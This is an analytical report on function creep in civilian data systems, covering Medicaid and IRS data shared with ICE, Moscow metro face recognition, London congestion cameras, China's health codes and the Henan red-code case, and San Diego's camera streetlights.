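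The most detailed account of the system behind it comes from a November 2018 Reuters investigation by Angus Berwick. ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, had helped build the database. According to employees of the card system and screenshots reviewed by Reuters, the database recorded a person's income, medical history and state benefits. It also recorded party membership and whether the person had voted, neither of which is obviously needed to hand out food.

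At the presidential election of May 2018, the ruling party set up stands near polling stations where voters, many of them hoping for a bonus, could have their cards scanned. The scanning is well documented, but it is less clear whether officials used the records against anyone. The database fields that Reuters described did not include how a person had voted. Opponents of the government have alleged that officials withheld food from people who refused the card or supported the opposition. These allegations can't establish how often this happened or whether the database played any part, since a local organiser handing out food boxes may already know the neighbours' politics.

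The system could still influence people without refusing anyone. A hungry voter who believes the scan reveals their vote has a reason to vote for the government, even if the belief is false.

### American health and tax records

Medicaid is the public health insurance programme for Americans on low incomes. States run it jointly with the federal government and send its records to a federal agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS). Immigrants without legal status can't enrol, but many are in the data because Medicaid can pay hospitals for emergency treatment of people who would qualify if not for their immigration status. States report those payments to CMS.

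For years the government promised not to use these records to find people for deportation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, had followed such a policy since at least 2013, and CMS made a similar promise on its website. In June 2025 CMS began sharing the data anyway, and in July the two agencies signed an agreement without telling the states or the patients.

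KFF's *Potential Implications of the New Medicaid Data Sharing Agreement* (2026) describes an agreement that would give selected ICE employees direct access, for renewable two-month periods, to a national database that includes names, addresses, Social Security numbers and ethnicity. The agreement's stated aim was to locate "aliens", but its text did not limit access to their records. The data covered nearly 80 million patients, according to Fortune (2026).

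Twenty states sued and won a first injunction in August 2025, though on narrow grounds. Judge Vince Chhabria found nothing "categorically unlawful" about ICE obtaining data from a health agency (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). He objected that the agencies had not properly considered the consequences before reversing a policy that patients relied on.

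The agencies then wrote down their reasons, and the judge accepted most of them. In the court's second *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued on 29 December, he called the documents "hardly masterpieces" but let ICE have five items about people living in the country unlawfully: immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. A federal statute already entitled the immigration authorities to any agency's information on the identity and location of foreigners. The order barred CMS from sharing any other data from the plaintiff states, which by then numbered 22. If CMS could not separate the permitted records from the rest, it could not share the permitted ones either.

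It was always going to be difficult to separate people without legal status from other immigrants in the database. KFF points out that the version available to researchers has no marker for them. The nearest category, people eligible only for emergency care, also includes immigrants who are in the country legally.

Nine days after the order, CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many with legal status. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. ICE passed the larger file to Palantir, a data company that also works with the World Food Programme. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that Palantir runs an app called ELITE, which shows ICE agents the addresses of people they may be able to deport. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media had reported that ELITE used Medicaid data to map potential targets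 and gave each address a "confidence score". That report, which Fortune relayed, is the main evidence that the records reached agents in the field.

Judge Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, but recalling data already sent was much harder. In July the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent the same file again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. ICE said it had deleted this second copy without using it for enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January version. Palantir said it had purged its copy, but an ICE official declined to promise that the agency had found every variation of the file.

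In September 2026 the judge ruled that ICE may not have the data of immigrants with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to work out an agreement protecting people who are in the country lawfully but temporarily. The limits still apply only to data from the 22 states.

Tax records have stronger legal protection. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) may disclose a taxpayer's address for a criminal investigation unrelated to tax, but only if the request includes the taxpayer's name and address and the recipient is "personally and directly engaged" in the case. After ICE and the IRS signed an agreement in 2025, ICE sent the IRS a file on about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses. The IRS returned 47,289, or just under 4%.

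The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that for about 90% of the addresses the IRS disclosed, it had matched a name and a taxpayer number but had not compared ICE's address with its own. The address field only had to contain a five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postal code, and some entries read "Unknown Address". The government told a judge that a single ICE employee had received all the results, and argued that an officer could be directly engaged in an investigation that begins with "a high-level view of agency data".

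In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington let the agreement stand, since tax law allows the IRS to give out an address in response to a proper request. In September it upheld an order blocking the bulk procedure the IRS had used to carry out the agreement. That procedure required no real address and did not restrict the data to the investigators on a case. The judges also warned officials of civil and criminal penalties for wilful disclosure, as FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports.

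A court in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already holds. In October, judges hearing the government's appeal suggested that the government's reading of the law could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*. The Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the agreement did not meet the requirements for keeping taxpayer data confidential, according to Law360's *IRS-ICE Data Sharing Deal Lacked Safeguards, TIGTA Says*.

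### What the four cases have in common

People kept supplying these registers with data because they needed the rations or medical care that depended on it. British mothers gave their sons' names to get ration books, and an immigrant with a medical emergency has little choice about going to hospital. Yet in a 2025 survey by KFF and the *New York Times*, 14% of immigrant adults said that they or a family member had avoided medical care since January because of immigration worries. Among those who were probably undocumented, the figure was 48%. The data sharing can't account for all of this avoidance, because the survey preceded CMS's public notice of the new policy and immigration raids had frightened people for other reasons. But the survey does suggest that people can start avoiding a службы they need if being on its register becomes dangerous enough.

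None of the four cases clearly passes the first test for function creep. From the start, Britain's register had military and security purposes, and the police could demand the card. Venezuela's card may have been political from the beginning, in which case the food was partly a pretext. Aadhaar and Medicaid were not built to catch anyone, but grain and health care are not small conveniences. The cases are therefore better evidence about dependence than about how a toilet paper dispenser or a car park barrier is likely to end up.

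The cases also differ in who expanded the registers' use. In Britain, the police stretched a power that Parliament had given them, and ministers eventually removed it. India's government extended the uses of Aadhaar, the Supreme Court restricted them, and Parliament and the government then extended them again. In the United States, two agencies agreed between themselves to change how millions of records were used, and the public learned of it from the press.

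The American case is the most useful for separating the effect of having a system in place from the effect of wanting to use it. The Medicaid records were available throughout the years when ICE had a policy of leaving them alone, and the judge doubted that CMS could have withheld them had the immigration authorities insisted. Reusing them would have taken about as little effort in 2015 as in 2025, but a new administration placed more value on deportation. This supports the rival explanation that a determined authority will act whether or not such a system exists. Without the records, however, ICE would have had to find current addresses for millions of people one at a time, and it would probably have found far fewer.

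## How did payment systems and entry gates come to serve the police?

Police can search a ration register. At a payment terminal or an entry gate, they can also wait for the people they want, who will come and show a face or a number plate. London's police gained the use of cameras that the city had installed to charge drivers. In China and Moscow, the link between facial recognition for payments and facial recognition for policing is weaker than it first appears.

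### From paying by face to searching for a face

To enrol in a face payment system, a customer supplies a photo. Software converts it into a *template*, a string of numbers describing the face, and the operator stores this with the customer's account. When the customer pays, a camera at the till captures their face, and the software makes a second template and scores how similar it is to the first. If the score is above a set threshold, the payment goes through.

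One-to-one matching also requires a way to identify whose template to fetch. Alipay, the payment service started by the Chinese company Alibaba, asked customers for a phone number when it launched "Smile to Pay" at a single restaurant in Hangzhou in 2017, according to Alizila's *Alipay Launches 'Smile to Pay' for Commercial Use in China*. Hong Kong Free Press reported that the machine then compared the customer's face with the verified picture on their account. Some users complained about having to type the last four digits of their number, and CGTN's *Alipay launches world's first commercial 'Pay with Face' kiosk* quotes one who called it "one step slower than the QR code". In a list of a million accounts, however, only about 100 would share the same last four digits, so typing them narrows the search a great deal.

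The Moscow metro's payment service, Face Pay, requires no typing. According to ID Tech's *Moscow Aims to Deploy Face Pay at All Metro Turnstiles*, passengers link a selfie to a bank card and a transit card, and a camera at the turnstile matches their live face against the stored data. Since passengers don't first say who they are, the software presumably has to compare each face with those of everyone enrolled, which would already be a one-to-many search, though only of volunteers.

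To serve as a police checkpoint, such a gate needs a second list, of people the police want. Different companies' face templates are generally incompatible, so the police would have to hand over photos or use the same supplier's software. The gate also needs a connection to the list, a threshold for raising an alarm, and officers close enough to stop the person. The existing camera is enough, and the gate can flag people who never signed up to pay by face.

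The police could instead take the enrolment photos and search for those faces in footage from other cameras, but this is less useful to a state that already has everyone's picture. All Chinese people over 16 must hold an identity card with a photo. Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence* shows that Moscow police have compared passport photos with images from city cameras. In both places, a gate is probably more useful to the police than a payment company's photos, because it captures a clear picture of a face at a known place and time.

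### Hangzhou and Qingdao

In August 2017, police in the Chinese city of Qingdao put 18 cameras at the four entrances to a beer festival. *Facial recognition IDs 25 suspects at Qingdao beer fest* (Xie, 2017) reports that the system captured 2.3 million facial images and raised an alarm when a face matched one in the police database by at least 85%. It flagged about 190 images, or roughly one in 12,000. Six officers near each entrance checked the matches and found that 25 of the people were wanted.

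The gates helped the police find fugitives, but also let them keep people out because of their past. Xie reports that the police turned away 19 drug addicts, caught five suspected pickpockets and ejected 32 other people. Sixth Tone's *Face Recognition Spots Wanted Suspects at Qingdao Beer Festival* (2017) reports instead that the 19 tested positive for drugs and that the police arrested them, making 49 arrests in all. Officers also persuaded four people they had once held as suspected pickpockets to leave. The four thought this was a coincidence and tried another gate, where the system recognised them again.

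The police ran this system from the start, so it wasn't function creep. They matched faces against a national police database and said that only law enforcement would have access to the images, which excluded even Yitu, the company that supplied the technology. Neither account connects the festival with Alipay. Sixth Tone also mentions three arrests in the Shenyang subway that May, but those followed the installation of a surveillance system rather than a fare payment system.

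Other gates had more to do with convenience. China Southern Airlines began using faces in place of boarding passes, and Beijing Normal University installed scanners so that only students could enter its dormitories. According to Hong Kong Free Press, a university official acknowledged early on that the scanners would "help us better monitor the students' whereabouts", but there is no report that the university passed the records to the police.

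Commercial and police systems in China therefore seem to have grown side by side, drawing on the same technology and sometimes the same industry. Commercial sales could have helped the police indirectly by paying for better software that the police could then buy. Yue Lin, a law professor at Shanghai University, told Hong Kong Free Press that technology companies were driving the trend and that the police had gained power without new authority. Testing this would require spending figures for both companies and police forces, and Xie and Sixth Tone don't report even who paid for the Qingdao cameras.

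### China's rules of 2025

China's national rules on face recognition, the *Security Management Measures for the Application of Facial Recognition Technology* (AGORA, 2025), took effect in June 2025. According to the English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, an organisation that relies on consent must make sure it is voluntary and given separately. Organisations can't make face recognition the only way to prove identity if another method would work. The rules also ban the equipment from private areas of public places, such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets, which would rule out a face-scanning paper dispenser inside a toilet.

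Some provisions make reuse harder. Face data must stay on the device that captured it, unless the person separately agrees to its transfer or another law provides otherwise. This rule removes the connection a police search would need. An operator that changes the purpose of its system must carry out a new impact assessment. One that stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the internet regulator and state what it uses them for.

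These rules restrict businesses much more than the police. The internet regulator issued them jointly with the police ministry, and other laws and regulations can override several of the duties. In public spaces, operators may install the equipment only where public security requires it, a condition that a police camera can meet more easily than a shop's. The rules also encourage organisations to check identities through state databases instead of building their own. That reduces the number of private databases, but it could give the state more records of where people have identified themselves. The rules exempt research and algorithm training. According to Baker McKenzie's *China* (2025), the regulator changed its 2023 draft partly to avoid restricting the technology excessively.

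### Moscow's metro

In the Moscow metro, police use face recognition to detain protesters, and passengers can pay by face. The police use came first, so it did not grow out of the payment system.

A Russian government decree of April 2017 required metro stations with the highest security rating to have video systems that could identify "target persons", and gave the police access to the data. Face recognition cameras followed in spring 2018, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). Moscow announced Face Pay, which lets passengers pay fares by face recognition, only in March 2021, according to Biometric Update's *Moscow Metro facial recognition payments system to add 200 turnstiles*. It opened at more than 240 stations on 15 October that year, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Metro Introduces 'World's First' Pay-by-Face System* (2021).

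In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an activist who was facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Police found pictures of Glukhin's protest on the messaging service Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a metro station a week after it. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283, for failing to notify the authorities in advance.

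Glukhin said the officers told him that the metro's cameras had identified him. This was hard to prove because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of face recognition. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how the police had identified him so quickly. In July 2023 the court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. By then Russia was no longer a party to the European Convention on Human Rights.

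Reuters' *Face control* (2021) describes another early case. In January 2021, nine months before Face Pay opened, police stopped the photo blogger Georgy Malets in the metro on his way to a rally and told him that a "Face-ID" camera had identified him. Reuters later reviewed more than 2,000 Moscow court cases and found that surveillance cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. Several cases explicitly mention a face recognition algorithm. Of 153 guilty verdicts that people appealed, about 90% stood.

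After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, police began using the cameras to stop people before they could protest. The monitoring group OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions that year, according to Masri's *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with the aid of US tech*. Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them. One man was on his way to the theatre with his wife and children. Police charged none of them.

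On the Russia Day holiday in June 2022, police detained 43 people in the metro, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022). The journalist Asya Kazantseva said police made her sign a paper acknowledging that people with minor offences on their record should not use the metro that day. Besides using the metro's cameras to find people, the police were using people's dependence on the metro to restrict where they went.

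Police next used facial recognition on men liable for military service. Human Rights Watch (2022) counted seven recent draft detentions that October and reported that the system had mistakenly flagged an activist, Yulia Zhivtsova, as a draftee. In October 2025 a rights group, Civil Alliance of Russia, said police had detained a 19-year-old client in the metro while he was contesting his call-up and had taken him to a conscription centre, where about 20 other young men were reportedly in the same position (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription*, 2025). This claim rests mainly on the group's account.

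Face Pay appears to have played a small part in the arrests. Biometric Update attributes them to a different system, Sfera, which the city's transport department operates, and at least 14 of the people Masri interviewed said officials had mentioned Sfera by name. VisionLabs supplies both systems, and Moscow had used its software for surveillance since 2018. Police told one woman that a security camera by the payment gate had recognised her. But Masri does not report that a Face Pay account led to any of the detentions, and the service is voluntary, so a protester could decline to enrol.

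Face Pay therefore passes the first test for function creep and fails the other two. Sfera and the city's other police cameras fail the first test because they were meant for security from the start, even though their range of targets has widened. If either system made the other cheaper, surveillance probably helped the payment service, because the city already had suppliers and experience. That could still change, since Moscow planned to put face recognition on every metro turnstile by the end of 2025, which would give the police many more well-placed cameras to use.

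### London's congestion charge

London's congestion charge meets all three tests. In February 2003 the city began charging drivers to enter the centre and used licence plate readers to catch those who had not paid. The public consultation had discussed only traffic and transport, according to The Register's *Does London mayor's 'ring of steel' breach UK Data Act?* (2003). In the week of the launch, the mayor, Ken Livingstone, said the cameras also had a security role and that he would keep them even if the charge failed. The Register questioned whether he was improvising.

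Police access then widened in steps.

| Period | What the police could get | Permitted purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2007 | Specific footage, on request | National security |
| From July 2007 | Live bulk data from the congestion charge cameras | National security |
| From July 2011 | The same, plus cameras enforcing the Low Emission Zone, a charge on polluting vehicles | National security |
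| From 2015 | Direct feed from about 1,300 cameras | Any crime |
| From May 2022 | Pictures of the vehicles as well, with more cameras possible after an assessment | Any crime |

The police and Transport for London (TfL), the public body that runs the cameras, had agreed on the bulk transfer in 2004. But TfL wanted a cabinet minister to certify that national security justified an exemption from data protection law, according to the Metropolitan Police Service's *Fifth Annual Report to the Home Secretary*. The Home Secretary signed the certificate on 4 July 2007, days after car bomb attacks in London and Glasgow. ITPro's *Police to use congestion cameras to hunt criminals* reported that a leaked Home Office document from the same month already contained plans to use the data against ordinary crime. In his 2007 blog post *Function Creep in London Congestion-Charge Cameras*, the security writer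 Bruce Schneier predicted that exceptions for "more routine police matters" would soon follow. Police use did expand in that direction, but it took more than seven years.

Boris Johnson, then mayor, made that change in January 2015. The Mayor of London's *MD1439 Delegation to Transport for London (TfL)* estimates that an equivalent network would have cost the police £32 million to build and £4.6 million a year to run. To use TfL's cameras, they set aside £134,000 for a public consultation and £51,000 for road signs. The total of £185,000 is less than 1% of the cost of building their own network, though it leaves out whatever they paid to connect to the data and use it.

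The installed cameras probably mattered more to the 2015 decision than to the one in 2007. The police already had about 1,000 plate readers of their own, so they clearly wanted this kind of data, but Johnson gave the £32 million saving as one of his reasons for sharing the cameras. That estimate came from people arguing for the change and may be too high, yet even at a tenth of the price, a second network would have cost 17 times as much as the consultation and signs. A government frightened by car bombs might have paid for one. It is harder to imagine the police spending that much to catch more burglars and uninsured drivers, which were among the benefits the mayor's office advertised.

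The law was only a modest obstacle in London. Transport for London had no power to give the police a direct feed, so the mayor let it use his own general power to promote "social development", on the grounds that preventing crime would promote it. German law, by contrast, allows truck toll data to be used only for tolling.

Johnson held a consultation, and about eight in ten people polled supported the change. But about half of those polled thought the police already had full access, so some of them may have thought they were approving the existing arrangement. This fits Koops's idea that a change can be imperceptible without being secret, since the mayor's office had published its plans and the public still didn't see how much was new.

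His successor, Sadiq Khan, widened the arrangement in 2022. The Mayor of London's *MD2977 Delegation to TfL to grant ANPRC data access to MPS* lets the police receive images showing a vehicle's make, model and colour. It also covers future charging schemes, though the police must first show that access to any additional cameras is necessary and proportionate. A Green Party member of the London Assembly threatened to sue because Khan had not consulted the public, according to On London's *Green Party AM in legal challenge over Met access*.

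The cameras London installed later are a less clear case of function creep, because their planners were already considering police use. Transport for London (2022) listed "the potential for camera sharing" among the subjects of its privacy assessment for about 2,750 more cameras, which would be used to charge drivers of polluting vehicles. The requirement to justify each extension seems to have slowed the sharing. In November 2024, two and a half years after his decision, Khan said that TfL and the police were still considering a live feed from "a limited number" of these cameras (Turrell and Khan (2024), in *Question No: 2024/3773*). Meanwhile, the police could ask TfL for the data when investigating a crime.

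## How can a health pass or a score be used to restrict people?

Police can use a camera at a gate to identify who has arrived, but officers still have to stop the person. Under China's Covid health code, bus drivers, shopkeepers and security guards did that work, turning away anyone whose phone did not show green. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou used the code against people who wanted their savings back.

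### How the health code worked

In early February 2020, with Wuhan in lockdown, other Chinese cities wanted people to return to work without spreading the virus. *Living in the era of codes* (Yu, 2022) describes how Alibaba's workplace app, DingTalk, had already developed a health code for monitoring employees after the New Year holiday, and how Hangzhou's public code was a simplified version of it. *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* (Cong) reports that Hangzhou requested the code on 6 February and that it went live within four days. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, launched a code in Shenzhen at about the same time.

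The codes spread quickly because people did not have to install anything. Each was a *mini app*, a small program that runs inside a larger app, in this case Alipay or WeChat, which people already used to pay for things and send messages. Within weeks, more than 200 cities had reportedly adopted similar programs. Yu puts the number of users at 986 million by the end of 2020, though Cong warns that such figures are hard to verify.

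Users entered their name, national ID number, address, symptoms and recent travel. The software combined these with other records, including phone locations and, according to *COVID-19 and Health Code* (Liang, 2020), online transactions. It then assigned each user a colour. Green let a person move freely, yellow usually meant seven days of quarantine, and red meant 14. Local rules differed, and a yellow code meant seven days in Hangzhou but 14 in Shandong province.

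Staff checked the codes at metro stations, restaurants, workplaces and the entrances to housing compounds. In many places, visitors first had to scan a QR code posted at the door, which showed their colour and recorded their location.

Health codes made daily life harder for people without smartphones. In an official survey that Yu cites, 27.2% of people who did not use the internet said they had trouble getting in and out of public places without a code, the most common difficulty reported. One of Yu's interviewees saw a bus driver, who risked losing his job if he broke the rules, order an old man off the bus. She brought up the man's code on her own phone so that he could stay. In late 2020 China's cabinet, the State Council, told venues that scanning must not be the only way in. The alternative it offered was an ID card that staff could use to look up the same health status, which helped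 people without phones but did not let anyone avoid the check.

### Who could change a colour?

Software assigned most of the colours, but people could overrule it. In August 2021, Zhengzhou Daily (2021) explained how residents could contest a yellow or red code. They had to give neighbourhood staff a negative test result, proof of identity, their travel record and a signed pledge. If the staff agreed that there was no risk, an administrator could turn the code green.

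A procedure like this was necessary because phone location is a crude guide to infection. Yu retells a story from WeChat about a flight that bad weather diverted to Chengdu, which was a high-risk city at the time. The passengers kept their phones off for half an hour on the ground, and their codes stayed green. The system could also give a red code to someone who had been nowhere near the virus. Someone had to be able to correct that error, but staff who can change a code by hand may also be able to falsify one.

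The rules also left officials some discretion. Chongqing's *Interim Measures on Health Code Management and Services* (2021) assigned red codes to patients, their contacts and anyone else who needed isolation "for other reasons". People with a red code were banned from going out. The city's big data department ran the system and handled appeals with officials from health, telecoms, the police and the "political and legal" bodies, which oversee the police and courts for the Party. The measures prohibited using personal information collected for epidemic control for any other purpose.

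### The red codes in Henan

On 18 April 2022, four small banks in Henan province shut down their online services, and later refused withdrawals at the counter. They had attracted depositors from across China, many through online platforms, by offering higher interest rates than the big state banks. In late May, hundreds of depositors protested outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital.

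More depositors came to Zhengzhou in June. For *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, Chang and Luo (2022) spoke to several whose codes had been green when they left home but turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station. Officially, Henan had no risk areas. The red code barred them from public places and public transport. Two said they ended up at a local school, where police told them to go back to their hometowns. Other depositors' codes also turned red when they scanned a Zhengzhou venue code from home.

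A woman in Zhengzhou told Sixth Tone that the codes of four relatives on her household registration had also changed. If so, somebody probably changed the codes using identity records rather than anyone's movements. An employee on the city's hotline blamed a database error. The woman's and her relatives' codes turned green again on 14 June, the day the press covered the story intensively.

The city's disciplinary authorities published their findings on 22 June. According to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 were already in Zhengzhou and 871 were outside the province.

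China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports findings that two officials, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, decided on the red codes without authorisation. Feng headed the social control department of the city's epidemic command centre, and Zhang was his deputy. Feng was also a senior official on the city's political and legal commission, so he had duties in both pandemic control and public order. Feng and Zhang passed the order to Zhao Yong and Chen Chong, officials responsible for social stability and health code management, and to Yang Yaohuan, deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development. These three had the codes changed.

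Feng lost his Party and government posts. Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, Chen a serious demerit, and Zhao and Yang a demerit each. These were all disciplinary penalties, and a lawyer told Sixth Tone that any legal liability would depend on further investigation. The announcement did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer details. The city's own authorities concluded that Feng and Zhang had acted alone, and many depositors found this unconvincing.

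Red health codes reappeared among depositors at Henan's rural banks on 7 and 8 July. In Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), nine depositors from different provinces say that their codes had changed although they had not left their cities. One said that hers turned green within minutes of a call to Zhengzhou's hotline. Another said that about 400 depositors had planned to present their demands in Zhengzhou on 8 July. Feng Hao's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (2022) reports that about ten people outside Henan saw a message attributing the high-risk rating to that province.

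Zhengzhou's data bureau said that a system upgrade had caused "technical issues", which it had fixed by 8 a.m. This is possible, especially if the June records were still in the system, but the timing was convenient enough for the city to raise doubts. Reporters talked mainly to depositors, so we can't tell from their accounts whether the fault affected other people too.

### What the installed code saved

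To stop the depositors, the officials needed a list of names and a few people with access to the system. The guards, scanners and phones were already in place across the country, paid for by other organisations. In the earlier inequality, the costs of setting up and running the coercive use were therefore both close to zero.

Zhengzhou could have obstructed the protest without the health code. Phoebe Zhang reports in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed depositors and sent them home, which police can do anywhere. But without the code, the 871 people outside Henan would have been much harder to deter, because the city would have had to find them and persuade police in other provinces to keep them from travelling. Two city officials probably could not have arranged that on their own authority. Having the system already in place therefore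 probably made more difference here than in the Medicaid case, where a new national government badly wanted the data.

The officials also acted without a new law, but the investigation found that they broke Henan's existing regulations on managing and changing health codes to do so. In 2021 the State Council had already said that officials should not use personal information from disease control for other purposes. These rules gave the authorities grounds to punish the five officials afterwards, but did not prevent the changes to 1,317 codes.

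The manipulation did serious political damage. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that such manipulation would jeopardise public support for the code. Feng Xianbin and Zhang may have expected that nobody would notice or be able to prove it, but more than a thousand people had the same grievance and many were already in touch with one another. Someone targeted alone would find it harder to show that a red code was deliberate. Chang and Luo mention a human rights lawyer who had earlier accused the authorities of altering his code to stop him travelling.

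The Henan case is good evidence about cost but weaker evidence about convenience systems. The health code existed to confine people who might be infected, so on its own it fails the first test for function creep, which requires a low-stakes purpose. Alipay and WeChat pass that test. If we start the case with those apps, it meets all three tests, because hundreds of millions of people had adopted them for payments and messages before authorities used them to restrict people's movements.

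However, that first step had its own strong motive. China was already controlling movement before the code existed, and housing compounds were issuing paper passes. Without the apps, it would probably have kept restricting people, but in larger groups and with more paperwork. The apps let officials sort people individually across most of the country within weeks.

### After the pandemic

China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, and venues stopped checking codes. The three state phone carriers shut down a separate "travel card" that had tracked people's movements between cities, and erased its data.

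Local governments differed in how they treated the health codes. According to the South China Morning Post's *What does China plan to do with mountain of personal health code data*, Guangdong province announced in February 2023 that it would destroy all the Covid data from its app, and did so that week. Caixin's *Disable China's 'Health Codes' as Soon as Possible* (2023) reports that Guangdong had only closed several services, such as the portals for children and the elderly, and set their data aside for destruction, while the code system itself was still operating.

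The city of Wuxi went further in March, deleting a billion records and shutting 40 apps, including a code that tracked visits to public venues, according to Sixth Tone's *Citing Privacy, Wuxi Deletes 1 Billion Pieces of COVID-19 Data*. China Daily reports that outside auditors and notaries took part to confirm that nobody could restore the data.

Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou province kept their health codes as part of their online government services. Shanghai's data centre said the code had uses in city administration beyond the pandemic. One anonymous source close to a provincial capital's data system told the South China Morning Post that the pandemic records were of "high quality" and likely to end up in a police database, but this prediction doesn't show that police have used them. The law professor Angela Zhang told the newspaper that governments no longer had a legal basis for keeping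 the data, but that the provisions for enforcing this were very weak.

### Does China score its citizens?

China's social credit system consists of many separate databases, blacklists and local projects, some of them quite low-tech. Yu finds no central score that ranks every citizen, although many foreign accounts describe one. Much of the system concerns companies, and government agencies can share records of whether a company has paid its taxes and obeyed regulations.

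The best-known restriction on individuals comes from a list rather than a score. Chinese courts publish the names of people who fail to comply with a judgment, typically by not paying a debt they can afford. People on the list can't buy plane tickets or travel by high-speed train. Like a red code, the ban is easy to enforce, since the booking system can reject a listed ID number. But a debtor has already had a court case and can normally get off the list by paying, whereas the Henan depositors had no hearing and the banks owed them money.

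Some cities have tried to score behaviour. In May 2020, Hangzhou's health commission proposed a permanent version of the health code that would rate people on their habits. Smoking five cigarettes would lower a person's score by three points, and walking 15,000 steps would raise it by five. The plan drew an outcry. Later that year, Suzhou introduced a "civilization code" that rewarded volunteering and obeying traffic laws, and was meant to give people with high scores priority in work and education. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why China's COVID-tracking QR codes raise surveillance concerns* reports that Suzhou withdrew it after four days of public criticism.

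Wuxi threatened to use credit records to enforce health code rules. In July 2022, the Monitor reports, the city announced that people who skipped their Covid tests would face a credit investigation and a ban from public places. The article doesn't establish whether the city carried out the threat.

Sesame Credit, a private score that Alipay's parent company launched in 2015, is probably one source of the belief in a national score. It gives users who sign up a score from 350 to 950, and a high score can spare them the deposit on a hotel room or a rented bicycle. In its best-known link with state penalties, Sesame lowered the scores of people on the courts' blacklist of debtors. There is no well-documented case of a court or ministry punishing someone for a low Sesame score.

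The payment companies' data may have mattered more to the authorities than their scores did. Liang, who has also studied social credit, found that the government depended on private platforms to assess credit. He adds that Alipay and WeChat can share health code data with local police, though his source is a March 2020 *New York Times* report.

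## What happened to San Diego's camera streetlights?

San Diego's camera streetlights began as a way to cut the city's electricity bill, whereas China's health code controlled people's movements from its first week. Over the next ten years, the city twice put cameras on its lamp posts and both times switched them off after a public dispute about police use.

### A loan for better lighting

In December 2016, San Diego's Environmental Services Department brought the city council an offer from General Electric to lend the city $30 million for streetlights that staff could dim remotely. The city would repay the loan over 13 years from its savings on energy. The new lights also carried sensors to measure traffic and find free parking spaces, and about 3,000 of them had cameras.

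According to the local news site Voice of San Diego, the hearings lasted a few minutes, and council members asked mainly about the interest rate and maintenance. One page of the council's documents listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" alongside "Parking" as available data services, but nobody asked about it. Councilman Chris Cate remembered staff assuring him at a briefing that the police could not get the raw video because another company held it. Another company did hold the video, but the police later asked for it.

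Goodman and Paul argue in *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (2020) that the contract made police use likely from the start. It provided for video cameras and gave city agencies access to the underlying data, and General Electric boasted that its lights were "actually data-gathering machines". Even so, energy saving was probably not a pretext, because the police did not ask for access when the lights went up. They took well over a year to realise that there were cameras inside, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article reposted by PANA, an immigrants' group that campaigned against the cameras. More likely, the company sold a product that could do more than its buyers had thought about. The project therefore passes the first test for function creep, which requires a low-stakes purpose.

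### From counting cars to investigating murders

In mid-2018, police investigating a homicide in the Gaslamp district noticed a streetlight camera at the scene. Lieutenant Jeffrey Jordon, who worked on special projects for the police chief, told Voice of San Diego that he was "hooked" from then on. Officers began using footage that August with City Hall's permission, and they had direct access by the end of the year. The police published rules for themselves in March 2019. Cate and another councilman who had voted for the lights learned from a reporter that police were using them.

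The system automatically deleted footage after five days, and its cameras could not turn, read licence plates or recognise faces. Goodman and Paul nevertheless count more than 200 investigations that used it. Critics of the police would welcome some of the results. One camera recorded a sheriff's deputy fatally shooting a fleeing man, and the footage later helped to convict the deputy.

The range of targets soon widened. Activists had understood that the police would use the footage only for certain serious crimes, but found that officers were using it to investigate vandalism. During the Black Lives Matter protests of May and June 2020, officers accessed the cameras at least 35 times in five days, looking for evidence against protesters accused of vandalism, assault and other crimes. San Diego's first camera network therefore meets all three tests for function creep.

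The police wanted to watch the streets years before the lighting project, as the rival explanation would predict. In 2010 the department set out to connect public and private cameras all over the city, but its software was incompatible and most of the feeds were useless. But after eight years the department still had no working network, and the lighting project supplied one without any effort from the police.

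### The traffic data stopped first

By early 2020 the project was in trouble as a lighting scheme. An internal memo described cost overruns, lax supervision and poorly trained staff, and the sensors had never produced all the data their supporters had promised. In May an electronics company called Ubicquia bought the technology. The city's contract expired in June, and its sustainability department asked Ubicquia to shut down the whole system so the city would not run up more bills.

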